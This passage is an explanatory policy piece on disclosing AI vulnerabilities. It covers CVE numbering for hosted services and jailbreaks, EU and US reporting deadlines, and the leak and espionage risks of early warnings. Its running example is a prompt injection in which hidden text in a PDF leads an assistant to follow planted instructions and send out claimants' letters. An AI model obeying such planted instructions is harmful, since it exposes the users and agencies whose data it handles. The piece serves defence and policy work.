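Flaws in hosted services can have CVE numbers. The CVE Program's *CVE CNA Workshop Meeting Notes 2024* (2024) describe a label, "exclusively-hosted-service", for flaws where every known affected product exists only as a hosted service. Customers who see this label know there is nothing to install.

Many AI flaws still don't get a CVE number. OpenAI's policy excludes most flaws on its own servers and those found through its normal internal security work. It therefore doesn't cover flaws found by OpenAI's own AI agents, even though they may soon find most of the company's flaws. OpenAI also excludes jailbreaks, and the CVE Program's rules give some support for this. They advise against treating a way around an "inherently imperfect" detection technique as a vulnerability unless the technique is fundamentally ineffective or has a specific fault. A filter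 that stops most jailbreaks is arguably an imperfect technique of this kind.

Mira's PDF exploits a flaw in the product and another in the model. The assistant can contact any website, which is a product flaw that the software firm can fix and give a CVE number. The model also follows planted instructions half the time, which is harder to number because the developer can reduce the problem but not remove it. A working group of the CVE Board has drafted a playbook on when AI vulnerabilities, including prompt injections, should get numbers.

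The lack of a CVE number also matters to governments. CISA lists vulnerabilities that attackers are known to be using and requires US civilian agencies to deal with them by set dates. CISA has listed only flaws that have a CVE number and a clear remedy. If attackers exploited a flaw in an AI service that had no CVE number, the flaw would not appear on the list, and an agency might never be told to check its records.

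### Legal duties to report

The law rarely requires anyone to tell a government about a flaw that nobody has exploited. Most reporting duties begin when an attacker exploits the flaw or when something goes wrong. The table gives the main rules and the deadline for the first report under each.

| Rule | Whom it binds | What they must report | First deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Makers of software and connected devices sold in the EU | Actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents affecting a product's security | 24 hours |
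| EU NIS2 Directive | Central government and mostly medium or large organisations in listed sectors, including cloud services and hospitals | Significant incidents | 24 hours |
| EU data protection law (GDPR) | Organisations that decide how personal data is used | Breaches that may put people at risk | 72 hours |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Developers of the most capable models | Serious incidents | Without undue delay |
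| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Providers of those systems | Serious incidents | 15 days, or less for the gravest |
| US defence contracts | Contractors that handle protected defence information | Cyber incidents | 72 hours |

Mira's report alone would not trigger any of these duties. The Cyber Resilience Act's reporting rules, which took effect on 11 September 2026, apply when there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has exploited a vulnerability without the system owner's permission. Someone who finds a flaw by testing her own account is not a malicious actor.

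Suppose the software firm then searches its logs and finds that somebody has used the PDF trick to steal letters. If the assistant is an app that customers install, the firm must send a national response team and the EU's cybersecurity agency an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notice within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of having a fix. It must also tell affected users and explain any steps they need to take. The Act covers the servers that an app depends on but mostly leaves out services that people use only through a browser, so the same flaw could fall outside the law if the firm offered the assistant only on a website.

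Once the benefits agency learns of the theft, it has 72 hours to notify the data protection authority, and it must tell the claimants if the risk to them is high. If the incident is significant, NIS2 also requires a warning within 24 hours. The software firm handles the letters on the agency's behalf, so data protection law requires it to tell the agency about the breach without undue delay. The model developer may have no contract with the agency.

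Under the AI Act, a "serious incident" is one with a grave outcome, such as a death, serious damage to health or property, lasting disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. A theft of letters could qualify as such a breach, but a jailbreak that produced only rude language would not be a serious incident. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have had to report serious incidents since August 2025. The reporting duty for high-risk systems matters less for now because the EU's Digital Omnibus on AI has postponed the main high-risk rules until December 2027, or August 2028 for some products.

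In the United States, civilian agencies must report incidents to CISA and follow its binding directives. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the order that created Gold Eagle, also required CISA to issue directives within 30 days to speed up agencies' defences. Two days after the order, CISA's acting director said a directive on managing vulnerabilities would come that week, according to Daily Security Review's *CISA to Issue Binding AI Security Directive This Week* (2026). These directives don't bind the companies that sell to agencies. Those companies' duties come from their contracts and usually begin when an incident occurs, not when a flaw is found.

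Reporting to Gold Eagle is voluntary, and Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* advises companies to consider liability and confidentiality before they join. A 2015 law protects companies that share security information with the government. According to National Law Review's *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026), when Gold Eagle opened, the law's core protections were due to expire on 30 September 2026, so a company deciding in July whether to join could count on them for less than three months.

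### Early warning and the risk of leaks

Any organisation told about an unfixed flaw might leak it before it is repaired. If each has an independent 1% chance of doing so, telling five carries about a 5% risk of a leak, and telling 100 about a 63% risk. The 1% is invented, but the risk rises quickly with any similar figure.

Of those 100 organisations, only the model developers and software firms that can repair the flaw need the hidden text in Mira's PDF, and there may be just five of them. The benefits agency needs to know only that it should stop giving the assistant letters from outside until a certain date. If that warning leaked, attackers would still get a hint, and AI tools can help them work out the rest, but they might not finish before the repair.

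How early to warn customers depends on how long the repair will take. OpenAI fixed its side of the flaw that Hacktron used in about 14 hours, so a warning would have reached many customers after the danger had passed. A notice afterwards, with dates to check against their own records, would have helped them more. Developers should warn customers early if retraining will take months and still let 5% of attacks succeed, because a complete fix may never come. They should also do so if attackers are already using the flaw.

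Developers have reason to keep quiet about a flaw, because warning competitors reveals a weakness in their product that a competitor could mention to customers. But silence can hurt a company too, because a competitor it didn't warn has little reason to warn it about the next flaw they share. The Frontier Model Forum's agreement may help its members with this problem, but it doesn't help the thousands of smaller firms that build on their models.

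Telling governments about a flaw early carries a different risk, because an agency might use it for spying. Chinese rules in force since September 2021 require makers of network products to report vulnerabilities to a ministry within two days. Microsoft suggested in 2022 that Chinese state groups were using more zero-days partly because of those rules. That is one company's inference, but it gives the worry some basis. In 2023 dozens of security specialists signed an open letter against the draft Cyber Resilience Act, arguing that it would give many government agencies access to a running list of unfixed flaws.

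The same objection applies to the American clearinghouse. Trump's order required the Treasury to consult the director of the National Security Agency when setting it up, and that agency also runs the secretariat for the process that decides which flaws the government keeps secret. The order does not forbid intelligence agencies from using what the clearinghouse learns. When the clearinghouse opened, the administration had not said how it would protect sensitive data, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026).

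The objection is strongest when a government learns of a flaw before the developer does, or when the repair takes months. It is weaker for the final version of the EU law, because the first warning need not explain how the attack works, and the response team that receives it can delay sharing overly sensitive details with other countries. Some attacker also already knows about the flaw. An intelligence agency could still learn from a rival's method, but the developer is working on a repair by then.

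Governments could answer much of the objection by forbidding their intelligence agencies to use flaws that companies and finders report for repair. Until they do, sending a report to a university instead of a ministry gives a finder only limited protection, because the US Defense Department sponsors the Carnegie Mellon institute that runs VINCE, where CISA also handles its own cases. A finder who distrusts the government could send the method only to companies that can repair the flaw, and give coordinators just the product, the dates and the precautions customers should take. CERT/CC would then have more trouble identifying other affected products, so the finder would have to do more of that work.
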